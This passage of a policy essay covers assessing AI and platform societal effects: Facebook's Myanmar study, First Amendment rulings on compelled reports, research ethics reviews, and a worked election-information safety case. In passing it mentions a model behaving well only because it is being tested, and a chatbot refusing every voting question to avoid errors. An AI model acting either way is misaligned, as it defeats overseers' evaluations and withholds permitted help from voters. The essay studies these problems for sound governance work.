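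Facebook commissioned the study from BSR, a non-profit consultancy, which did the work between May and September 2018. BSR staff visited Myanmar and interviewed about 60 people, including some whose rights were at risk. Facebook published the report that November and accepted its conclusion that the company had not done enough before 2018 to stop people using the platform to incite violence.

BSR recommended that Facebook adopt a formal human rights policy, enforce its content rules more strictly, preserve evidence of abuses and prepare for Myanmar's 2020 election. It also warned that Facebook alone could not make the changes the country needed.

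The report's effect is hard to judge. Facebook had already banned the army's commander-in-chief in August 2018 and was hiring Burmese-speaking reviewers. By the third quarter of that year, it was finding 63% of the hate speech it acted on in Myanmar before anyone reported it, up from 13% at the end of 2017. Most of that improvement came before the report came out, and pressure from the United Nations, journalists and local groups could explain it. The human rights policy is easier to connect with BSR's advice, but Facebook did not adopt it until March 2021.

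The study came more than a year after the worst violence began. By then, local groups had been warning Facebook about hate speech for years, but the company had no obligation to investigate the warnings at a fixed time. BSR's recommendations for the 2020 election were more timely because it wrote them before the election.

An assessment can also focus on the wrong part of a platform. In 2022 Amnesty International concluded that Facebook's algorithms had amplified content against the Rohingya, but BSR's recommendations dealt mainly with governance, content rules and enforcement. The European reviewers later raised a similar problem with the first Digital Services Act assessments. Both cases suggest that companies and their consultants find it easier to study users' posts than the product itself.

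### Compelled opinions in American law

A US state could not simply copy Article 34. The First Amendment restricts the government's power to make people speak as well as to silence them, and a compulsory report is speech. Governments can usually require companies to state plain, uncontroversial facts about what they sell. If a law makes a company express a view on a contested subject, courts generally apply strict scrutiny, and the government must show that the law serves a compelling purpose and that no less restrictive law would do so.

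The US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, decided two relevant cases in 2024. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, a trade association of internet companies challenged a California law on children's privacy and safety. Before offering a new online service that children were likely to use, a business had to write an assessment of how the service might harm them, including by exposing them to harmful or potentially harmful content. It also had to plan how to reduce the risk. In August 2024 the court upheld an order blocking these requirements because they probably violated the First Amendment.

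The court objected that California was making companies form opinions about which speech might harm children and then act on those opinions, in effect as censors for the state. It held this view even though the assessments would go to the state's attorney general in confidence. The judges indicated that a law requiring companies to measure and report other kinds of risk might be acceptable, but they objected to making companies report the risk that children would encounter speech the state disliked.

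*X Corp. v. Bonta*, decided that September, concerned reports rather than risk assessments. California required large social media companies to tell the attorney general twice a year whether they defined categories such as hate speech, extremism, disinformation and foreign political interference, and how they moderated them. A lower court had treated these as ordinary factual disclosures, but the Ninth Circuit disagreed, because deciding what counts as hate speech or disinformation means taking a political position. It suggested that a narrower law might require a company to say whether it moderated certain categories without defining them, or to publish a sample of removed posts.

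Both rulings were preliminary, so the court decided only which side was likely to win. California settled the second case in February 2025, agreeing not to enforce the contested reporting rules. In the first case, a district court blocked the whole children's law again in March 2025, and the state appealed. New York had meanwhile passed a law much like California's rules on moderation reports, and X sued over it in June 2025.

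A law requiring AI developers to report whether their models harm public discourse would probably face the same objection, because the state would be making developers decide which influences on public opinion are harmful. The objection would apply even if a chatbot's answers were not protected speech, because the company's own report certainly would be.

Narrower questions would be safer. A state could ask how often an assistant gives voters the wrong polling date, how many accounts produced more than 100 letters to public officials in a week, or what share of test answers mentioned each party's tax plans. The answers would be facts about the product, though a company could still argue that the choice of questions is political. The letter count would help the ministry more than a company's opinion on the health of democracy. Officials or independent researchers could draw conclusions from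 the figures in their own name, without forcing the developer to adopt them.

California's SB 53 is less exposed to a First Amendment challenge because its definition of catastrophic risk leaves out public opinion. This gives American legislators a legal reason to prefer a narrow list of risks, separate from the arguments about measurement. A company can still add societal effects to its own scaling policy, since the First Amendment restrains governments.

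### A paragraph at the end of a paper

Computing researchers have tried rules that are easier to study because hundreds of people follow them at once. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, required every submitted paper to include a statement of its broader impact, covering ethical issues and both good and bad consequences for society. Researchers submitting theoretical work could write that they foresaw no such consequences. The organisers said they would not reject a paper solely because of its statement, but could reject research on serious ethical grounds.

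Priyanka Nanayakkara, Jessica Hullman and Nicholas Diakopoulos (2021) read a sample of the statements closely. Authors raised subjects including bias, privacy, labour and the environment, and some recommended ways of preventing harm. They differed greatly in how specific they were and how much uncertainty they admitted. Carolyn Ashurst and colleagues (2022) collected the statements from all of the roughly 1,900 accepted papers. They concluded that authors need a reason to take the task seriously, clear guidance on what the organisers expect, and open discussion of the results.

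In 2021, the conference replaced the separate statement with a checklist that also covers reproducibility, data and research ethics. Authors state on it whether they discussed any potential negative effects on society, and they can answer no and give a reason. The new format came with more guidance and required less from authors whose work had no obvious application, but it also allowed a one-word answer.

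These studies analysed what researchers wrote, so they cannot show whether anyone changed a project. Changes were unlikely because researchers wrote the statements after finishing their experiments, when they could do little about a danger they noticed except describe it or withdraw the paper.

### Review before the money arrives

Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review, which began with a grant programme for AI research, requires researchers to complete the process before they receive their funding. Applicants describe the main risks their project poses to society, state a general principle for reducing each one, and explain how they will apply it in their design. A panel of academics from several disciplines reads the statement and can ask for changes.

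Michael Bernstein and colleagues (2021) evaluated the review's first year, in which the panel considered 41 proposals. The issues it raised most often were harm to minority groups, the need to involve a wider range of people, possible misuse, and who was represented in the data. Of the 26 researchers who answered a survey, 58% felt the review had influenced their project's design, and all 26 were willing to go through it again.

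With so few answers, the true share could plausibly be between 37% and 77%, rather than 58%. The researchers were also describing their own conduct to colleagues, and "influenced" could mean anything from a reworded paragraph to a new method. As with environmental impact statements, some of the changes might have happened without the review. Assigning the review to projects at random would give firmer evidence, but it would not show whether the changes had prevented any harm to society.

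### Conditions for a useful study

The Stanford figures are the best sign in these cases that a social assessment changes what people build. But the Stanford process differed from the NeurIPS rule in that it came earlier, outsiders responded to the researchers, and the grant depended on completing it. Nobody has varied these features separately, so the comparison cannot show which one mattered most.

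The effect of a review's timing is the easiest to explain. Researchers can revise a plan in a few hours, but changing a finished experiment may take a year. Changes are also harder for a company that has already trained a model or promised a feature to its customers. The drawback of early review is that the panel has to work from predictions.

Outside review seems to help when the reviewer can withhold something, such as funding. Pornhub's auditor and BSR were both independent enough to criticise the companies that paid them, but neither could make those companies act. Stanford's panel could hold up a grant, though it had no more expertise than they did in predicting the future of society.

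A requirement to study social effects can be enforced without demanding a favorable result. Stanford withholds money until researchers have dealt with the panel's questions, but it sets no level of social harm that would disqualify a project. Temu was likewise fined for a poor study. Both arrangements go further than a bare duty to conduct a study but stop short of the kind of release condition that critics fear, because somebody judges the quality of the work without having to decide how much damage to public debate is too much.

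A university panel has an easier job than a regulator facing an AI company. The panel's applicants are colleagues who can usually wait a few weeks for a grant. A developer racing its competitors would resent the same delay far more and would have lawyers to argue over every question. The Commission needed a team of investigators, independent product tests and about two years to show that one marketplace's assessment was inadequate.

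## How a requirement could be written

A regulator will have fewer disputes over a rule that makes clear what counts as breaking it. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to define thresholds for intolerable risk and accepted that it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed one. Rules about societal effects should be just as clear, so that a developer can tell from its own evidence whether it has broken them.

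### Three existing provisions

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025), from the University of California, Berkeley, proposes thresholds for eight kinds of risk, including persuasion, discrimination and socioeconomic disruption. Under the paper's misinformation threshold, a model is an intolerable risk if its outputs contain "misinformation causing immediate severe harms that can be further exacerbated by accelerated spread". The paper's example is false information about vaccines during a pandemic.

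A developer could not reliably tell that it had failed this provision. It would have to measure the severity of the harm and trace it to its model's answers, which it could do only after the harm had happened. The word "immediate" also excludes the slow loss of trust in the media that worries Raman and colleagues elsewhere in the paper. They offer a template that comes closer to passing the test, in which the reach of misinformation spread by hostile users grows by x% and engagement with it passes y%. If x and y had values, a developer with access to a platform's data could check whether both thresholds had been met. The data would show how far false content had spread, but not how it had affected readers.

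*AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025), a companion document from the same Berkeley centre, is a voluntary guide for developers. It lists "Impacts to societal trust or democratic processes" among the factors that can make a harm significant, severe or catastrophic. From this item alone, a developer could tell whether it had considered such impacts, but not whether they were too large. Barrett and colleagues strengthen this item elsewhere in the guide by advising developers to set thresholds for unacceptable risk, to use their assessments when deciding whether to proceed, and to keep track of important risks that they cannot yet measure.

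The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) is a method for assessing how an AI system might affect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. One of its questions begins, "Are there cumulative or aggregate impacts of the system on affected persons". A related prompt concerns wider harm from several systems that serve similar purposes. It would apply, for example, if judges in one court system used four similar drafting tools. But a developer can fail a question only by not answering it. The method is also non-binding and lets its users choose the thresholds.

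These documents are more useful for finding effects than for judging them, so a drafter could borrow their questions but would have to set numerical thresholds with little guidance. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, a white paper by Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), found it unclear which thresholds would be appropriate even for advanced AI in general.

### The drafting choices

The drafter must first decide which effects to cover. Raman and colleagues include "an unwelcome alteration of values and societal norms" in their definition of intolerable risk. People disagree about which alterations are welcome, so a rule in those words would leave the developer to decide which ones count. A workable rule names an effect, the people it concerns and a comparison. For example, it might cover wrong answers that a model gives voters about how to vote in a national election, compared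 with the answers they would get elsewhere. The rule should also require the developer to publish which effects it left out and why.

A gain in capability, the usual trigger for a study, is a poor trigger for studying effects on institutions. Anthropic publishes a risk analysis outside its normal schedule when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. An old, cheap model that gained 20 million users before an election would not meet that condition. Reach is a better trigger, and the Council of Europe suggests estimating how many people a fully deployed system would affect, over what area and for how long. A rule could require a study when a service reaches a tenth of a country's adults, when a national election is six months away, or when a developer starts marketing a model to courts. If none of these conditions applied, the developer would not have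 to do a study, which would keep the burden off small companies.

A standard of evidence needs a measure that is valid, meaning it reflects what it is supposed to reflect, and reliable, meaning different assessors get the same result. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks*, applies these two ideas from social science to the first version of Anthropic's policy. They are just as useful for studies of societal effects. For example, a count of user complaints about wrong voting information is reliable because two assessors would agree on the number, but it is not valid because a person who has the wrong polling date usually doesn't know it.

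The drafter also has to decide how close to the harm to measure. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, published by GovAI, contrasts capability thresholds with *risk thresholds*, which limit the harm itself. A risk threshold might limit how many percentage points a system can add to the chance of criminals using it to cause a given amount of damage. Risk thresholds are more principled but harder to use. For voting information, a risk threshold would limit the number of people who lose their vote because of a wrong answer, which nobody can count before release. The error rate in the answers is a compromise, since a developer can measure it before release and it is clearly connected to the harm.

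Barrett and colleagues assign work to those with the information and ability to do it, much as the World Internet Conference report does. For voting information, the developer would run tests and sample its records, while election officials would decide which answers are correct.

A developer could publish a social study's methods and figures while withholding private conversations and any test questions that the developer will face again. The study could follow the practice for Anthropic's public Risk Reports, in which the company already undertakes to disclose the existence of each redaction and aims to give a brief reason.

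A bad result does not have to stop a release. Raman and colleagues write that some thresholds should lead to stronger risk management instead of a halt, and that misinformation may not warrant one. The Council of Europe ranks responses from most to least preferred: avoid the harm, reduce it, restore people to their earlier position, and compensate them. A voter misled about the polling date can be put back in that position only if they learn the right date before the polls close, so the rule should fix the response and its deadline in advance.

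Studies should be repeated when the model, its use or the world around it changes. The Council of Europe recommends repeating the review until the developer retires the system, and doing so more often when conditions change quickly. If a court changed the registration deadline three weeks before an election, an answer about the deadline that had passed every test would become wrong, even though the model hadn't changed.

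### Four designs

Different answers to these questions produce different kinds of rule. The table compares four.

| Design | Main cost | Enforceability | Ease of evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published study with no effect on release | The study itself | Easy to check that the study exists, hard to check its quality | High: a vague study is enough |
| Required section in periodic risk reports | Low, because the reports already exist | Moderate: readers can compare one report with the next | High at first, lower once the figures must stay comparable |
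| Release condition with a threshold | High: testing, delay and lost sales | Strong if the threshold is a number, weak if it is an adjective | Moderate: the developer can train for the test or lobby over the number |
| Staged release with monitored indicators and agreed responses | High and continuing | Strong if an outsider sees the data and the responses are fixed | Moderate for a hosted model; the design fails once the weights are public |

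A requirement to publish a study is the easiest kind to introduce, and it suits effects that researchers barely understand. The study could test, for example, whether officials misjudge public opinion when a chatbot has written most of the letters to a consultation. It would be too early to set a pass mark, but a ministry could immediately use the result to change how it interprets the letters it receives.

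A section in a periodic report would make a developer come back to the subject. If Anthropic tracked the same error rate in every Risk Report, a reader could see it getting worse. However, the company does not publish a report with every new model, so a model could reach the public well before the section that covers it. Enforcement would also be limited. Anthropic commissions an outside review of its compliance about once a year, but the reviewers look at whether the company followed its main procedures and not at outcomes, so they could flag a missing section but not a poor one.

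A release condition makes it clearest whether a developer has failed, so it also gives developers the strongest reason to push for a looser threshold. Kasirzadeh warns that parties who want less scrutiny can manipulate thresholds that lack a rigorous justification. If a regulator proposed a maximum error rate of 1%, a developer whose system had a rate of 1.5% would argue for 2%. The regulator could defend the limit more easily if it were based on an outside measure, such as the error rate of the electoral authority's own telephone helpline.

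Kasirzadeh proposes staged release, in which developers begin with a limited release and expand it only after showing at each stage that it is safe. Her proposal addresses catastrophic risks, but the Council of Europe also treats phased deployment as a way to limit harm to people's rights and to democracy. For the ministry's consultation, a developer could give a new model to a small share of its users and count the accounts that write more than 100 letters to officials in a week. If the number passed an agreed limit, the developer would cap bulk letters and warn the ministry before expanding the release.

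Releasing a model in small stages can hide effects that depend on scale. Suppose a full release would add 10,000 letters to a consultation that normally draws 2,000. A release to 5% of users, chosen at random across the country, would add about 500, which officials might take for an ordinary busy month. A release to everyone in a few districts would be more informative, because councils there would see the full effect on their own consultations.

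### One branch of a safety case

The following branch of a safety case combines a release condition with monitoring. All its figures are invented. A company wants to offer a new model through its own chatbot before a national election and claims that *the model will not materially worsen voters' access to correct voting information*.

The word "materially" needs a definition before any testing begins. Here it has two parts:

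- Fewer than 1% of answers to voting questions contain an error that could cost someone their vote, such as a wrong date or a wrong rule about identity documents.
- People who use the chatbot are at most two percentage points less likely to find the right information than people who use other sources.

*The accuracy test.* The company stops changing the model. Election officials then draw up 1,000 questions, in proportions that match a random sample of what people asked the previous model, and mark the answers. They find 4 errors, a rate of 0.4%. Another 1,000 questions might have gone worse, so the company calculates a one-sided 95% upper bound. This is the error rate *p* at which a result as good as 4 errors or fewer would occur only 5% of the time:

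P(4 or fewer errors in 1,000 questions, at error rate *p*) = 0.05

The solution is *p* ≈ 0.9%, just inside the limit. With 5 errors the bound would have been about 1.05%, and the model would have failed. Anyone with the marked answers can repeat the calculation.

Raman and colleagues cite a common standard for medical products, 95% reliability shown with 95% confidence, and suggest that other sectors could set their own levels. A developer could meet the medical standard with 59 correct answers out of 59. Showing 99% reliability with the same confidence would take 299 out of 299.

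A good model can also fail because the sample is too small. A model with a true error rate of 0.4% will still make 5 or more errors in 1,000 answers, and so fail, about 37% of the time. With 5,000 questions it would almost never fail, though officials would have five times as many answers to mark. The company must fix the sample size in advance, because otherwise it could repeat small tests until it passed one.

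An average can hide a serious problem for one group. Suppose 50 of the questions concern citizens voting from abroad, and the model answers all 50 correctly. The upper bound on its error rate for that group is still 5.8%, because 50 questions are too few to establish a lower one. To cover those voters, the case needs several hundred questions about them.

*The user trial.* The company also has to test whether people who use the chatbot find the right information, because a chatbot could avoid errors by refusing every question about voting, and people can misread a correct answer. It pays an independent survey firm to recruit 4,000 volunteers. Half use the new chatbot, and half use whatever they would otherwise have used. Everyone has to find the registration deadline, the polling place and the accepted identity documents for their own address. In the chatbot group 91% get all three right,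 compared with 90% in the other group. Allowing for chance at the same 95% level, the chatbot group could still be about half a point worse, which is within the two-point limit.

After release, the company draws 1,000 real voting questions at random each week and removes personal details, and officials mark the chatbot's answers. If more than 3% are wrong (at least 31 answers), the company carries out an agreed response within 24 hours. It stops the chatbot from answering voting questions and has it link to the electoral authority's website instead. It also tells the authority and, where it can, contacts the users who received wrong answers. The company may restore the feature only after the model passes the accuracy test again.

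This alarm would catch a large failure quickly. If the true error rate jumped to 4%, one weekly sample would have about a 94% chance of revealing it. But a steady rate of 2% would make the original claim false without setting off the alarm. The case needs another rule to catch this, such as withdrawing the claim if four weeks of samples contain more than 40 errors in 4,000 answers. Weekly sampling is also too slow when voting is three days away, so the company should sample daily at the end of the campaign.

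A model that passes the test can still mislead many people. If voters ask three million questions, an error rate of 0.4% produces 12,000 wrong answers, and a rate of 3% produces 90,000. An electoral authority might reasonably want to limit the number of errors as well as the rate, and to require stronger safeguards as the service grows.

### What the branch leaves unproven

The branch supports only a claim about information. It does not show that the model leaves turnout unchanged. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall of half a percentage point from a turnout of 60%, an experiment would need about 150,000 people in each group and access to records of who voted. The branch also does not show anything about trust, because voters could receive the right polling date from the chatbot and still believe a rumour that officials will miscount the votes.

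The evidence also covers only what voters ask the chatbot. A campaigner could use the same model to write thousands of messages that appear to come from election officials and give the wrong date. Every answer in the weekly sample could still be correct while those messages circulated. A developer would need a separate branch about impersonation, with its own evidence. It would need another branch about slant in the chatbot's account of the parties' tax plans, because the officials could not simply mark those answers right or wrong.

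The claim does not extend to copies of the model on other people's computers or to another firm's product built on it, because the user trial and the monitoring cover only one service. Even if the branch holds for each of five competing chatbots, it does not show what happens when voters consult several and receive answers with conflicting errors. Kasirzadeh similarly criticizes scaling policies because each model can meet their requirements while the models' combined effects are overlooked.

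### Ways around a requirement

Voting information is a good example partly because it is easy to measure, but a developer might choose to measure only that for the same reason. Its report could present excellent figures on polling dates while the company did nothing about letters to ministries. Barrett and colleagues advise tracking risks that nobody can yet measure, which would partly address this problem. The developer would have to keep an entry for effects on consultations, state what evidence it lacked, and report what it had done since the last report to obtain some. A stronger remedy would be to let an outsider, such as the electoral authority, choose at least one of the indicators.

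A developer can also improve the accuracy figure without improving the service. It might train the model on the test questions, so officials should write new ones after the developer has stopped changing the model. It might classify difficult questions as legal advice and leave them out of the weekly sample. Or it might describe a new model as a minor update to avoid a new study. A rule could prevent this by requiring a new accuracy test after any change that alters more than a set share of the answers, whatever the developer calls the change.

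Liability can also discourage companies from studying harms. If a company studies a harm and confirms it, a regulator or an opposing lawyer can use the study as evidence, while a company that never looked can say it did not know. Its lawyers may therefore advise against a study or keep the results under legal privilege. A duty to investigate removes much of the advantage of not knowing, particularly if companies must register each study with an authority before it begins, so that the authority can see when results are missing.

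A drafter could go further and reduce the penalty for a problem that the developer finds, reports promptly and corrects. US aviation works partly in this way. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days generally avoids a penalty for it. The protection should cover fines but not claims for compensation, because the company's honesty does not reduce the loss of a person harmed by a wrong answer. A company that concealed its findings should lose the protection. Kasirzadeh calls for mechanisms to hold developers responsible when they wrongly classify a dangerous model as safe. Protection for honest reports would not conflict with that, because it could cover a company that ran the agreed test properly and had bad luck without covering one that chose a test it expected to pass.

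### Reviewers

A competent outsider could see most of these evasions, so the choice of reviewer matters a great deal. Anthropic asks that its external reviewers have experience with dangerous capabilities, and it particularly wants people who know how tests for such capabilities can mislead, for example when a model behaves well only because it is being tested. That experience suits a report on sabotage or weapons, but most of it would be little use for checking a claim about voters.

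Reviewers of social claims need to know how social evidence can mislead. Volunteers in a trial may be more interested in politics than other voters, people who distrust institutions may not answer surveys, and a fall in complaints may mean that users have given up. A review of the voting branch would need a survey statistician, someone who has run elections, and an engineer who can tell whether the weekly sample is random. For a claim about drafting tools in courts, judges or lawyers would replace the election specialist. The Council of Europe recommends teams with technical and non-technical members, and suggests consulting the people a system may affect, above all those with little influence over its design. For voting information, those people might include citizens abroad and people who vote in a minority language.

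Anthropic's rules on reviewers' independence carry over to studies of societal effects better than its rules on their expertise. Neither a reviewing organisation nor the individuals who do the work may have a financial interest in the company, and those individuals may not have a close personal relationship with anyone there. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body separate from management, must approve the company's choice of reviewer. Reviewers may publish criticism as long as they protect confidential information.

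Repeat business can compromise a reviewer's independence. Anthropic gives teams whose "revenue, reputation and success depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies" as an example of reviewers to avoid. A firm that earned 80% of its income from AI developers would not fit that description, though it could still fail the broader requirement that a reviewer have incentives to be candid. A law could limit the share of a reviewer's income that comes from the industry, perhaps to a fifth. It could also require developers to pay into a common fund for reviews and have an electoral or judicial body appoint the reviewers, so that no company chose its own. Reviews of political claims need another safeguard, because a financially independent panel can still lean towards one party. Panel members should disclose their party ties and be allowed to publish a dissent.

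Reviewers need access to the data as much as they need independence. Anthropic gives its reviewers a nearly complete report and expects to spend some time answering their questions, but its policy does not commit it to sharing the underlying data. A reviewer checking the voting branch would have to draw a new sample from the usage records, since the company could otherwise have picked the 1,000 questions itself. Anthropic also asks reviewers for public comments within 30 days of sending them the report. They could mark 1,000 answers again in that time but probably could not repeat a trial with 4,000 volunteers, so they would need to approve the trial's design before it began.
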